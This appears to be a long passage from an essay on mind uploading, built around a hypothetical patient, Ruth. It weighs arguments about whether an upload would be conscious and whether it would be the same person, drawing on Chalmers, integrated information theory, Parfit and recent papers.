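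The other check is to test the upload on records of Ruth's memories that the AI did not see while rebuilding her. A reader commenting on Harms's *Nectome* suggested using a person's recordings this way. Ruth could also write down things that nobody else knows, along with questions about them, and seal both away. If the upload answered $n$ randomly chosen questions correctly, the checkers could be 95% confident that its error rate on memories of that kind was below about $3/n$, or 1% for 300 questions.

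But a real Ruth would not get everything right, just as the people in Park and colleagues' study did not always repeat their own survey answers. She should therefore take the test twice before she dies, to show how often she disagrees with herself. She would also have to decide which pages of her diaries to give the AI, because any page that helps it rebuild her can no longer be used to check its work. The sealed answers would have to stay secret for decades from an AI that might be very good at finding things out.

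Sealed answers also cover only what Ruth can put into words. The people who knew her are the obvious judges of whether an upload has her temper and sense of humour, but an AI could learn to please them.

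## Would an uploaded mind be conscious?

An upload could answer every one of Ruth's sealed questions, delight the people who knew her and still feel nothing. Being conscious here means having subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee or the ache of a bad tooth. In *Facing Up to the Problem*, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Scientists have no agreed explanation of why brain activity comes with experience, so they can't tell whether a machine is conscious by inspecting it. They have to start from a living brain, which they know can be conscious, and ask how much of it could change before the experience disappeared.

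### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) gave the best-known argument that an accurate enough upload would be conscious. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He defends a form of functionalism on which two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. He defines a system's organisation as its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs from outside. The description must be detailed enough to determine what the system would do in any situation, and Chalmers thinks a neuron-level description of a brain probably is.

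He argues by assuming the opposite. Suppose that a silicon copy of Ruth's brain, with exactly the same organisation, would feel nothing. A surgeon could then turn Ruth into that copy by replacing her neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaces, so the remaining neurons, and Ruth herself, behave as they would have without the operation. She begins the operation with rich experience and ends it with none, so her experience must either vanish at a single step or fade along the way.

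If Ruth's consciousness vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron would take her from fully conscious to not conscious at all. The surgeon could then turn her experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers points out that no known law of nature contains a jump like this, and that any place for the jump would be arbitrary.

To show what is wrong with the idea that experience would fade, Chalmers describes Joe, a man halfway through the operation who is watching a basketball game. The players' bright red shirts look pale pink to him, the roar of the crowd sounds like a distant rumble, and his throbbing headache has shrunk to a twinge. Yet Joe talks about dazzling colours, complains about the noise and asks for an aspirin, because his brain is organised as it always was. He is sincere and reasons as well as ever, but he is wrong about nearly everything he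 feels and has no way to find out. Penrose had suggested that something like this might happen to Moravec's patient. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that the experience never fades, in which case the silicon copy is conscious too.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who does notice that she is losing her sight as chips replace her neurons. When her doctors hold up a red object, she wants to cry out that she has gone blind, but she hears her own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that nothing in her brain could be producing this thought. Her remaining neurons, he argues, fire just as they would in an untouched brain, where they would produce no such thought, and Searle would hardly want to say that the chips produce it.

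A second thought experiment is meant to show that the copy would also have the same experiences as the original. Suppose that replacing Ruth's whole brain would turn her experience of red into one of blue. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so replacing some tenth of her brain must make a noticeable difference. The surgeon installs a silicon version of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them. Each time he flips the switch, the colour Ruth experiences as she looks at an apple changes, but she doesn't notice.

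### Can people be that wrong about their own experience?

Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. It depends on the idea that a rational, attentive person can't be hugely mistaken about her own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010) doubts this in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He does not find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the replaced part sends the rest of the brain exactly the same signals as before.

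Some real patients are badly wrong about what they experience, such as people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is damaged and Joe's is not. But the philosopher Ned Block objects that it is odd to call Joe healthy when his introspection is failing completely. Arguing that he must be healthy because he functions like everyone else assumes that function is all that counts. A milder example of being wrong about one's own experience is the patient tested by Pinto and colleagues, who had not noticed that the two sides of his vision no longer combined automatically.

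Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's objection and adds a way to deny that Joe's experience would fade. If consciousness is a pattern of activity that has to occur in a brain, replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that the thing containing it is a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else. Likewise, Joe never has a pale, muffled experience, though at some stage there is no definite answer to whether he still has his original, vivid one.

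This reply has to allow borderline cases in which a being is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. Many philosophers find such cases hard to imagine, but they may be unavoidable anyway, since conscious animals evolved from single cells by very small steps. The reply also requires experience to belong to the brain's activity as a whole. Otherwise the surgeon could replace only the neurons for vision, leaving Joe blind, unaware of his blindness and fully conscious in every other way.

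Gao's *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism* (2026) reverses the procedure, starting with a silicon system and gradually replacing its parts with living neurons. Gao uses the reversal to argue that preserving a system's organisation guarantees less than optimists about uploading suppose. The reversal does weaken one source of the original replacement argument's appeal. If we start with Ruth, it seems obvious that one chip can't matter, so we are inclined to say she stays conscious throughout. But if we start with a machine we assume is unfeeling, it seems just as obvious that adding one neuron can't make it conscious. Both sequences pass through the same half-silicon systems, so at least one of these intuitions must be wrong.

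Chalmers's argument does not rest on the intuition that one step can't matter, though. If the replacement ran backwards, experience would first appear faintly in a machine that had been talking about dazzling colours all along, and that machine would be as wrong about its experience as Joe is. Gao's reversal is a good reason not to trust the feeling that gradual replacement is safe, but critics still have to explain how Joe could be so wrong about his own experience.

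### Why the hardware might matter

Integrated information theory (IIT) is the most mathematical rival to functionalism. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who devised it, reasons that an experience exists for the system that has it, however others describe that system, so it must depend on what the system's physical parts do to one another. The theory assigns each system a number, Φ (phi), which measures how much more its parts together constrain its past and future states than they would if the system were cut at its weakest point. When systems overlap, the theory holds that only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

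Supporters of IIT point to the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons but contributes little to consciousness. IIT explains this by the cerebellum's wiring, which consists of many modules that hardly affect one another. Critics object that the theory also implies that strange things are conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted the result.

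In an ordinary computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the physical layout is the same whether the machine is running a spreadsheet or an emulation of Ruth. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes a 2024 analysis in which Graham Findlay and colleagues compared a small network of on-off units with a simple computer simulating it. The two were functionally identical, but by IIT's calculations they were not equivalent in experience. If that holds for brains, an emulation of Ruth in a data centre would not have her experiences, however accurate it was. A machine with a separate physical component for each neuron, connected as her neurons were, might have them.

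Chalmers would apply the replacement argument here too. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's tasks and keep written records, until one person does all the work, much as a processor does. Behaviour stays the same at each merger, so if the experience disappeared, there would have to be another case like Joe, who is wrong about his own experience. A supporter of IIT has to accept that there would be such a case.

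### Why life might matter

Searle held that consciousness is a biological process, like digestion. A computer model of a stomach can't digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a computer model of a brain to have experiences. In his best-known argument, a man in a room answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols, which is all a program does, isn't enough for understanding.

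The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a more specific reason to doubt the replacement argument. Besides passing on signals, neurons regulate their own chemistry and keep themselves alive, and Seth thinks these activities can't be separated from what the brain computes. If so, no chip could do everything a neuron does, and the operation could not begin.

Chalmers answers that his principle concerns systems with the same organisation as a brain. If silicon can't have that organisation, the principle remains true but doesn't apply to silicon. This answer would not help Ruth, who would be paying for a machine.

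In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) go further than Seth by treating experience as fundamental to nature and arguing that only a living, self-maintaining body can be a subject of it. On their account, being a subject means undergoing the process of staying alive, which continues even in dreamless sleep. They consider whether a machine could have felt qualities without being alive, and reply that these would need a name other than "consciousness". That reply weakens their case as it applies to uploading, because if an upload could enjoy music and dread the dentist, Ruth would not mind what those feelings were called.

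Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, builds an argument on a distinction from computer science. An ordinary program is "immortal" because its owner can move it to a new machine when the old one breaks. A "mortal" computation depends on the quirks of the particular hardware that learned to perform it, and ends when that hardware does. Wang, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, lists three features of mortal computation and finds each of them in consciousness:

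- It needs a constant flow of energy. The brain's energy use falls sharply in deep anaesthesia and coma.
- It belongs to one physical system, just as an experience always belongs to a particular subject.
- It wears out along with its hardware, as consciousness does in dementia and death.

On this view a chip might copy a neuron's electrical signals for a while but could not stand in for it over the long term, because the neuron's behaviour depends on nearby blood vessels and glia. Wang concludes that uploading faces a dilemma. If the upload isn't conscious, there is no point in it. If it is conscious, it must be a mortal system with a consciousness of its own, which is not Ruth's. (Whether a conscious upload could be Ruth is the subject of the next section.)

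These parallels don't show that consciousness is a mortal computation, though they are real. A laptop also needs power and wears out, but people don't treat this as evidence about whether it is conscious. Someone who measured a system's quirks precisely enough could copy it, even if it had adapted to them. This might be impossible in practice, but Wang's argument depends on it being impossible for a more fundamental reason.

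### What would a machine have to reproduce?

Some critics think functionalists misunderstand computation. Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that functionalism gets the relation between physics and information wrong, and that an AI can therefore simulate consciousness but never instantiate it. A related, older worry is that with a clever enough code, an observer could match the changing states of a rock to the steps of any program, including a program for Ruth's brain. Since the rock is presumably not conscious, such a match can't be enough for consciousness.

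Kanai and Ma reply by tightening the functionalist's definition. Under their version, a machine has the right organisation only if its states are real distinctions in its own physics, and only if it would respond as the brain would if someone interfered with its inner parts. They illustrate this with a device that has two binary variables, $x$ and $y$, and an input $u$. At each step, $x$ takes $y$'s previous value, while $y$ becomes 1 if exactly one of the old $x$ and the input was 1, and otherwise becomes 0. The output is $x$. If both variables start at 0, a single pulse of input makes the output turn on at every second step.

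An engineer could build this device from two memory cells that keep updating each other. She could also make a table listing the correct output for every possible history of inputs, or a long chain of circuits with fresh parts for each time step and no loop. All three would produce the same outputs, at least until the chain ran out. But if she held $y$ at 0 in the two-cell device, the blinking would stop. The table has no part corresponding to $y$ that she could hold, and in the chain she would have to hold a different part at every step. Because the three machines are organised differently, a functionalist of this kind can say that only the first has what the original had.

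If consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, then any machine with the same organisation as a brain is conscious in the same way. Kanai and Ma prove this as a theorem, and admit that it follows almost at once from their definitions. Their work is useful because it clarifies what each side must specify. Anyone who denies that an emulation is conscious has to name what it lacks, whether that is metabolism, an electric field or a high Φ. Functionalists have to say at what level of detail the organisation must match. Kanai and Ma concede that they have no rule for choosing that level, whereas IIT does. Kanai and Ma also do not claim that today's computers already qualify as conscious.

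### Asking someone who is half machine

Two proposals would use a living person to test whether an uploaded mind is conscious. Watanabe would connect a subject's living hemisphere to an artificial one and show her a scene. If the artificial hemisphere is the right one, it receives the left half of her visual field. If she reports seeing the whole scene, Watanabe would conclude that the machine has experience and that this experience has merged with hers. The test is attractive because it needs no theory of consciousness and the judge is a conscious human being.

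However, her living hemisphere might be doing all the seeing. A cochlear implant lets its owner hear by turning sound into signals for the auditory nerve, but nobody thinks the implant itself hears. The artificial hemisphere could be an elaborate implant of this kind. Suppose the experimenters removed it and fed the same pulses into the same axons from a recording. Her left hemisphere would receive the same input as before, so she would give the same report. She would also give the same report if the recording had replaced a real, conscious hemisphere. Her report is therefore evidence only about the signals that crossed the gap, not about whether anything on the other side was conscious.

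A defender of the test could argue that the corpus callosum carries too little detail to supply half a visual field, so if the subject's experience were rich, part of it would have to be located in the machine. But her report of a rich experience would have to pass through the same few fibres, and people often overestimate how much detail they see.

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a less drastic experiment, the chip test, in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. Surgeons would use a chip to replace a small part of a patient's brain that supports some conscious experience, perhaps part of her vision, and then ask her whether anything was missing. If she noticed no gap in her experience, that would be evidence that chips can support consciousness, but if every chip they tried left a gap, that would be evidence that they can't.

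In 1995, Chalmers predicted what would happen if a chip replaced part of a patient's brain. If the chip works, she will say that nothing has changed. He thought her report would be hard evidence to dispute, but everyone should expect it whether or not the chip supports experience, because the rest of her brain is receiving normal signals.

David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel made this criticism more precise in 2021 by asking who the test is for. It is meant to persuade people who suspect that a chip could do everything a piece of brain does and still leave the patient without the experience. Those people have the same reason to distrust what the patient says once the chip is helping to produce her answers. Anyone who trusts her answers probably had little doubt about chips already. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this an audience problem, though they think the test could still help people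 whose views fall in between.

Both experiments could also expose a faulty device. If Ruth said that half the room had disappeared, her surgeons would know that the hardware was not doing what her brain had done, and they could stop. That would be of some use to a patient deciding whether to rely on a machine. If Ruth noticed no change, the result would be harder to interpret, even for her, because Joe was just as sure that nothing had changed.

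### What experts expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

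| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |
| Could some brain simulation be conscious, in principle? | 88% |
| Could some machine learning system be conscious, in principle? | 70% |
| Will the first digital mind be a brain simulation? | 15% |
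| Will it be a machine learning system? | 50% |

The respondents thought brain simulations were in principle the most likely candidates for digital minds, but they expected machine learning systems to arrive first because companies are investing so heavily in them. Some cited the replacement argument as a reason to think digital minds are possible.

These numbers are probably higher than experts in general would give. Caviola and Saad warn that they recruited through networks of people who already take digital minds seriously. The answers also varied with background. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5% among the digital-minds researchers and 15% among the seven forecasters. Philosophers of mind as a whole are more divided. In a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, the most popular view of consciousness was functionalism, which 36% accepted or leaned towards. The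 88% is the chance that some brain simulation could be conscious, which is a much weaker claim than that a particular company's model of Ruth would be.

### Which kinds of upload each theory allows

The theories disagree most about an emulation running on ordinary computers, which is what most people imagine when they think of uploading.

| If this view is right | A model built from records | An emulation on ordinary computers | Artificial neurons or hemispheres in special hardware |
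|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | No reason to expect Ruth's experiences | Conscious, if detailed enough | Conscious, if it works as the brain does |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious as a person is | Not conscious as a person is | Could be conscious, if the physical connections are right |
| Biological naturalism | Not conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious, unless the parts are alive |
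| Mortal computation | Not conscious | Not conscious | Perhaps conscious, but as someone else |

A model built from Ruth's diaries does badly throughout because it copies what she wrote, not how her brain produced it. A functionalist could still think the model had experiences of its own, if its workings were of the right kind, but the replacement argument does not support this.

According to IIT, whether uploading preserves consciousness may depend on whether software or physical components replace the neurons. Moravec's robot surgeon gradually replaces the brain with programs running on a computer, so by IIT's standards his patient would lose her consciousness layer by layer while pressing the button to say that all was well. If the surgeon instead installed a physical artificial neuron for each one he removed, she might stay conscious under IIT. Watanabe's hemispheres raise the same issue,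 because his spiking network could run as software or be built in hardware with a separate component for each neuron. Ruth could therefore guard against being wrong about IIT by insisting on the hardware version. Functionalists would have no objection to it, but it would cost far more, since someone would have to build and connect tens of billions of components.

She can't guard against biological naturalism being true in this way. If Searle or Seth is right, preservation is worth buying only if it might restore a living brain, which favours ordinary cryonics over chemical fixation.

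## Would the upload be the same person?

If the functionalists are right, the upload could be conscious, remember Ruth's wedding and be glad to be alive. But Ruth would get what she wanted only if the upload were the same person as her.

The word "same" can mean either exactly similar or numerically identical. Two new copies of a paperback are exactly similar, but they are separate objects, and burning one does not harm the other. Numerical identity is the relation a thing has only to itself. Ruth is numerically identical to the six-year-old in her mother's photographs, although the two are not very similar. An upload could be exactly similar to Ruth and still be a different person.

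Philosophers mostly agree on the logic of identity. If *a* is *b*, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*, and if *b* is also *c*, then *a* is *c*. They disagree about what makes a person who exists now the same person as someone in the future.

### What Ruth might be

On one view, called animalism, Ruth is an animal and exists for as long as her organism stays alive. Scan-and-copy would leave a dead animal and a running computer, so she would not survive it. Weber points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that gradual replacement is different, because animalists usually treat the brain as one organ among others. Replacing it with silicon would then be no more fatal than replacing a heart with an artificial one. But Ruth would still die when the cancer killed the rest of her body.

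Many people find animalism hard to accept because of what it implies about brain transplants. If surgeons moved Ruth's brain into another body, the person who woke up would remember being Ruth, but on the animalist view Ruth would be the body left behind without a brain. Animalists reply with a puzzle that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. When Ruth sits in a chair, a human animal sits there too, and it has a healthy brain, so presumably it thinks. If Ruth is not that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair, and she can't tell which of them she is.

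Since the early twentieth century, most philosophers writing on the subject have held that survival depends on the mind instead. The simplest version, which relies on memory, fails. A student pays a library fine. She becomes a lawyer who remembers the fine, and then an old woman who remembers the law career but not the fine. The memory test implies that the lawyer is the student and the old woman is the lawyer, but that the old woman is not the student, which is impossible. Later versions require only psychological continuity, a chain in which each stage of a person's mental life depends causally on the one before.

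Supporters of this account disagree about which causes count. On the wide version, any cause will do, including a microscope and a computer, so Ruth could survive scan-and-copy. On the narrow version, her mental life has to continue in the same brain, which rules out scan-and-copy. Whether she could survive gradual replacement then depends on whether a brain can turn into silicon and still be the same brain.

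Branching is the main difficulty for all these versions. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, compares uploading someone to one computer with uploading her to two. If Ruth were uploaded to two, both minds would be continuous with her, but they would be two people and she is one. The usual repair is a rule that a future person is Ruth only if nobody else is continuous with her at the time. Under this rule, Ruth survives if the operator starts one copy but ceases to exist if he starts a second, even on another continent.

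The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person is whoever continues her most closely, a theory that *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) summarises in terms of similarity. On this theory, Ruth's survival would depend on who else existed. A single copy might count as Ruth if she had died, but no copy would while she was alive, because she would be the closest continuer.

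All of this conflicts with the strong intuition that questions of identity must have a yes-or-no answer. If surgeons replaced half of Ruth's brain with silicon, she would want to know whether the person who woke up would be her. Joseph Butler in the eighteenth century and Richard Swinburne in the twentieth concluded that identity is a further fact, beyond any facts about brains and memories, and that it requires an indivisible soul, but nobody knows whether a soul would remain after surgeons replaced neurons with chips.

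| If this account is right | Scan-and-copy | Gradual replacement | Artificial hemispheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism | Ruth dies | She survives until her body dies | She survives until her body dies |
| Continuity in the same brain | She dies | She survives, if it is still the same brain | Doubtful, because her brain divides |
| Continuity by any cause, without branching | She survives, if only one copy runs | She survives | She ceases to exist, at least while there are two minds |
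| Closest continuer | She survives, if she has no better continuer | She survives | It depends on whether one mind is closer than the other |
| A further fact, such as a soul | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Counting the minds

The artificial hemisphere is the hardest case because the procedure itself involves branching. The Uehiro Oxford Institute counts the minds in the case of C, the patient whose upload outlived his body, and the same method works for Ruth. Once each of her living hemispheres has merged with an artificial one, there are two hybrids. If an operator then joined the artificial halves to each other, there would be three minds: her living left hemisphere, her living right hemisphere and a complete artificial mind. Reconnecting the living halves as well would reduce the number to two.

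These minds can't all be Ruth. If hybrids *A* and *B* were both Ruth, they would be the same person. But a stroke could kill *A* while *B* lived on, and a person can't be both dead and alive at once. So at most one of them is Ruth, and it is hard to see why it should be one rather than the other. A third mind would add another candidate without settling which one is Ruth.

The closest-continuer theory might break the tie, but in a way few people would welcome. If Ruth's left hemisphere controls her speech, the hybrid that contains it might be slightly more like her, in which case she would survive as that hybrid.

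The Uehiro Oxford Institute compares the operation to an early embryo splitting into identical twins, which happens to about one embryo in 200. On whether the embryo survives, the Institute writes, "Maybe. Yes, and also no." The twins are two different people, so the embryo can't have been both of them, yet it seems odd to say that it died.

Watanabe's own schedule avoids the stage with three minds, because the living halves would die before an operator joined the artificial ones. The number of minds would go from one to two and back to one. If the operator instead joined the artificial halves first and then disconnected them from the living ones, two living minds would be left to die of cancer, each remembering that she had agreed to the procedure to avoid dying.

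Going back to one mind raises its own difficulty, because the final upload can't be identical to both hybrids either. Taken literally, the rule against branching also has the strange result that Ruth would cease to exist while there were two hybrids, and would exist again once the operator had joined the artificial halves and only one mind was continuous with her.

This count assumes that cutting the corpus callosum divides consciousness. If Pinto and colleagues are right that it doesn't, the surgery might never produce two people, and the argument about *A* and *B* would not apply.

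The host mind may be a fourth candidate. The Uehiro Oxford Institute treats the artificial halves as empty, but Watanabe expects them to be conscious before anyone connects them to Ruth. If so, it may be simplest to say that the host mind goes on existing and acquires Ruth's memories. The host and Ruth were once two separate beings, so if the upload is the host, it is not Ruth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone erases Charlie's memories and gives him those of Guy Fawkes, who died centuries ago. Philosophers have long argued over whether the result is Guy Fawkes brought back to life or Charlie with somebody else's memories.

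### "No point of death"

Watanabe defends his route by arguing that Ruth would never die along the way. According to Research Features, both streams of consciousness in a split-brain patient continue from the original one, with "no point of death" when the surgeon cuts. He told Tada that the whole process would be "completely seamless". This is persuasive for the first cut, since split-brain patients wake up and carry on with their lives. But it doesn't show which of the later minds is Ruth, just as the lack of a moment of death when an embryo splits into twins doesn't show which twin is the original embryo.

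An unbroken stream of consciousness may also matter less than it seems. Patients keep their memories after surgeons cool them until their brains show no electrical activity. Wiley describes a patient who recovered after her neurons had not fired for an hour, and nobody thinks that a new person woke up in her body. If Ruth could survive a complete gap in her experience, she wouldn't need unbroken consciousness to stay in existence. Unbroken consciousness might not be enough, either. Weir reports an objection by Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, the philosopher who devised the chip test, that experience could continue throughout a procedure and yet belong to the patient at the start and to somebody else by the end.

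Watanabe also appeals to memory. In a passage of his 2022 book that Weir quotes, he says that people who woke in a machine with all their memories "would not pause and wonder who we are". That is probably true, but a scanned copy with all of Ruth's memories would not wonder either, and Watanabe thinks that copy would be someone else.

### Does it matter how fast the neurons are replaced?

Many people who would refuse scan-and-copy would accept gradual replacement. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this preference is a mistake. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then describe an intermediate procedure, instant replacement, in which artificial neurons settle beside the real ones, learn what each one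 does, and then all take over at once.

Instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. A copy made from a scan might be across the room from the original brain, but even an artificial neuron that touches a real one has its centre 10 to 100 micrometres away. If a jump of that size is safe and a jump of several metres is fatal, then survival must either fail at some particular distance or fade over a range of distances. Wiley and Koene see no reason why it would do either.

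Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. At 10,000 neurons a second, a surgeon would need about 100 days to replace Ruth's brain, and at a million a second, one day. Again, there seems to be no speed at which she would stop surviving. Wiley and Koene conclude that either all three procedures preserve the person or none does, and they think all three do.

Weber replies that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces a car's parts over many years, it is still the same car. If the mechanics scrapped every part overnight and assembled the same model from new ones, the owner would have a different car. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object persists by causing its own later states through parts that already belong to it. A new part takes time to become one of them.

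He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part needs three units of time to become established. If a mechanic replaces $k$ parts in each unit of time, $3k$ of the parts are still new at any moment once the work is under way, so the established share is

$$L = 1 - \frac{3k}{100}.$$

The share is 97% when the mechanic replaces one part per unit of time, 85% at five parts and 70% at ten. If the mechanic replaces everything at once, no established parts remain, so Weber concludes that the original no longer exists.

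We can do the same calculation for Ruth if we suppose that an artificial neuron must work for a day before it becomes established in her brain. In the 100-day operation, about 860 million of her 86 billion neurons would be new at any moment, so 99% of her brain would always be established. At the end of the one-day operation, almost none of it would be. But the time a neuron really needs might be a second or a year, and Weber gives no way to measure it.

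Weber accepts that his view implies either an exact speed of replacement at which Ruth would stop surviving or a range of borderline speeds at which it is indefinite whether she survives, just as there are borderline heaps of sand. Wiley and Koene had already objected to the comparison with heaps. They say everyone agrees that a mound of sand is a heap and that a single grain isn't, whereas the question here is whether slow and instant replacement differ at all. Weber's car example answers this well for cars, but to extend the answer to Ruth he needs the narrow view, on which she has to keep the same brain. Someone who holds the wide view can agree with everything he says about cars and still think that Ruth would survive a sudden change of brain.

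Weber has shown that it is reasonable to prefer the gradual method, which is all he claims. Wiley and Koene have not shown that this preference is a fallacy.

They also point out that gradual replacement could produce two candidates for being Ruth. A surgeon might save every neuron he removed from her and reassemble them in another body. Weber's account suggests a reply. He argues that if a statue by Michelangelo crumbled and someone rebuilt it from the same dust, the result would be a replica, because the statue's earlier states would not have caused its later ones in the right way. By the same reasoning, the silicon brain that had been working all along would be Ruth's, and the reassembled one would be a replica. This reply doesn't help with Watanabe's hybrids, because each would contain half of her working brain.

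### Is a person more like a novel or a painting?

Wiley and Koene compare people to books, which survive as long as any copy does. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, asks what would have to be true for that comparison to hold. As a child, he wondered how his father's fax machine could send a sheet of paper down a telephone line when the sheet was still there afterwards. The machine was sending instructions, which a printer at the other end used to mark a new sheet. Goldwater argues that uploading can likewise send only information, so Ruth can be uploaded only if she is the information in her brain and not the brain itself.

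A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if someone has scanned the pages, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the photographs of it are. If Ruth is like the novel, she could exist in a thousand places at once, and every copy would have an equal claim to be her. If she is like the painting, an upload would be a reproduction. According to Goldwater, the leading theories of personal identity all treat people as particular things, like paintings, including the psychological theories that supporters of uploading tend to rely on.

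Goldwater does not count gradual replacement as uploading, because nothing leaves the body and the result would be a cyborg. He uses this against an argument by Chalmers, who imagined replacing 1% of a brain each month. The patient seems to survive each step, and so the whole series. Chalmers then imagined speeding up the process until it became instant, and concluded that people could survive instant uploading too. Goldwater answers that speeding up gradual replacement does not turn it into uploading, just as replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit, however quickly, is not the same as faxing it. Weir adds that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego, so a small replacement can be harmless even if a complete one is not.

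Goldwater's objection is strong when the upload runs on a computer elsewhere. It is weaker against Wiley and Koene's instant replacement, which happens inside the skull. It is unclear how the objection applies to Moravec's procedure, in which a surgeon connects the patient's brain to a nearby computer and only later cuts the connection.

Goldwater takes no position on whether people could be information. Parfit thought it would be odd to love an abstract type as one loves a person, and Goldwater replies that people do love symphonies. A more practical worry is that if Ruth were information, she would survive as a file that nobody ever ran, just as a novel still exists when its last copy sits unread, and she would gain nothing from it. A thousand running copies would not stay the same for long, either. Wiley, who also thinks of personal identity as a kind of information, accepts that two copies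 stop being the same type as soon as their experiences differ.

His solution is to look backwards. Each copy can truly say that she used to be Ruth, and it is a mistake to ask which of them Ruth will become. This removes the contradiction, but only by giving up identity in the ordinary sense. Ruth also has to decide before the operation, when she can only look forwards.

### Should Ruth care whether the upload is her?

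The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people in Ruth's position were worrying about the wrong thing. He believed that a person's survival consists only of physical and psychological connections, much as a nation's survival consists of continuity in its people, territory and institutions. When the connections are partial, there may be no fact about whether the same person still exists.

Weir adapts an argument of Parfit's to uploads. Suppose that a single copy of Ruth on one computer would be as good for her as ordinary survival. Starting a second copy elsewhere takes nothing away from the first, so it can't turn a good outcome into one as bad as death. Yet if branching ends a person's existence, Ruth survives in the first case and not in the second. Parfit concluded that she has reason to want continuity, which is present in both cases, rather than identity. The Uehiro Oxford Institute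 similarly ends its discussion of C by saying that, on some views, what matters to him would be preserved even though none of the resulting minds was exactly him.

Weir argues that people who hope to become immortal by uploading need one theory of identity to explain why they want it and the opposite theory to explain why it is possible. They want to go on living themselves, and Parfit argued that so strong an interest in one's own future makes sense only if identity is a deep further fact. But people who think uploading would work usually say that a person is just a pattern, and on that view, if Parfit is right, identity doesn't matter.

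One reply, from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, is that someone who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are just solids with six square faces should start valuing such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Likewise, someone who learns that her survival is just unbranched continuity should start valuing that continuity. Weir answers that a person who prizes amethyst for a magical power to prevent drunkenness, and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, can sensibly value it less.

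David Lewis tried to reconcile identity with continuity. If Ruth is going to branch, he suggested, there are already two people in her chair, like two roads that share a stretch before they fork, and both people survive. Parfit replied with a case where one branch soon ends. If the operator destroys the second computer after an hour, one of the two people dies, although somebody continuous with her lives on in the first computer. Wanting to survive is therefore still different from wanting to be continued, and Lewis conceded that a person in such a case could rationally want only to be continued.

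Weir's dilemma is a good objection to advertisements for eternal life, but it applies to much more than uploading. If Parfit is right, Ruth's interest in waking up tomorrow is reduced in the same way, and nobody would advise her to refuse a cure for that reason. On Parfit's view, a perfect upload would be worth about as much to her as a cure. Weir is more convincing when he says that anyone who values continuity should value it less as it weakens. That counts against artificial hemispheres that fill gaps in her memory with guesses, and even more against a model built from her diaries.

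### What could anyone find out?

Experiments could settle some of this. Ruth's sealed questions would measure how much of her memory had reached the machine, and so how strong the continuity was. Better studies of split-brain patients might show whether the surgery produces two minds or leaves one.

Physics could also bear on branching. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) argues that the puzzles about duplicated people never arise, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Experiments might show whether a mind depends on such states. But Ruth's quantum state changes constantly and she survives, so survival can't require an exact match. Two slightly imperfect copies would therefore raise the same puzzle as two perfect ones.

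No experiment could show whether a conscious upload with all of Ruth's memories was Ruth. Wiley points out that an interview would give the same result either way, and so would a scan. Wiley and Koene complain that nobody could ever test a link between survival and the speed of replacement. They are right, but their own conclusion is also untestable, so they rely on the principle that simpler theories are better. Weber also appeals to simplicity and thinks it favours treating people like other objects.

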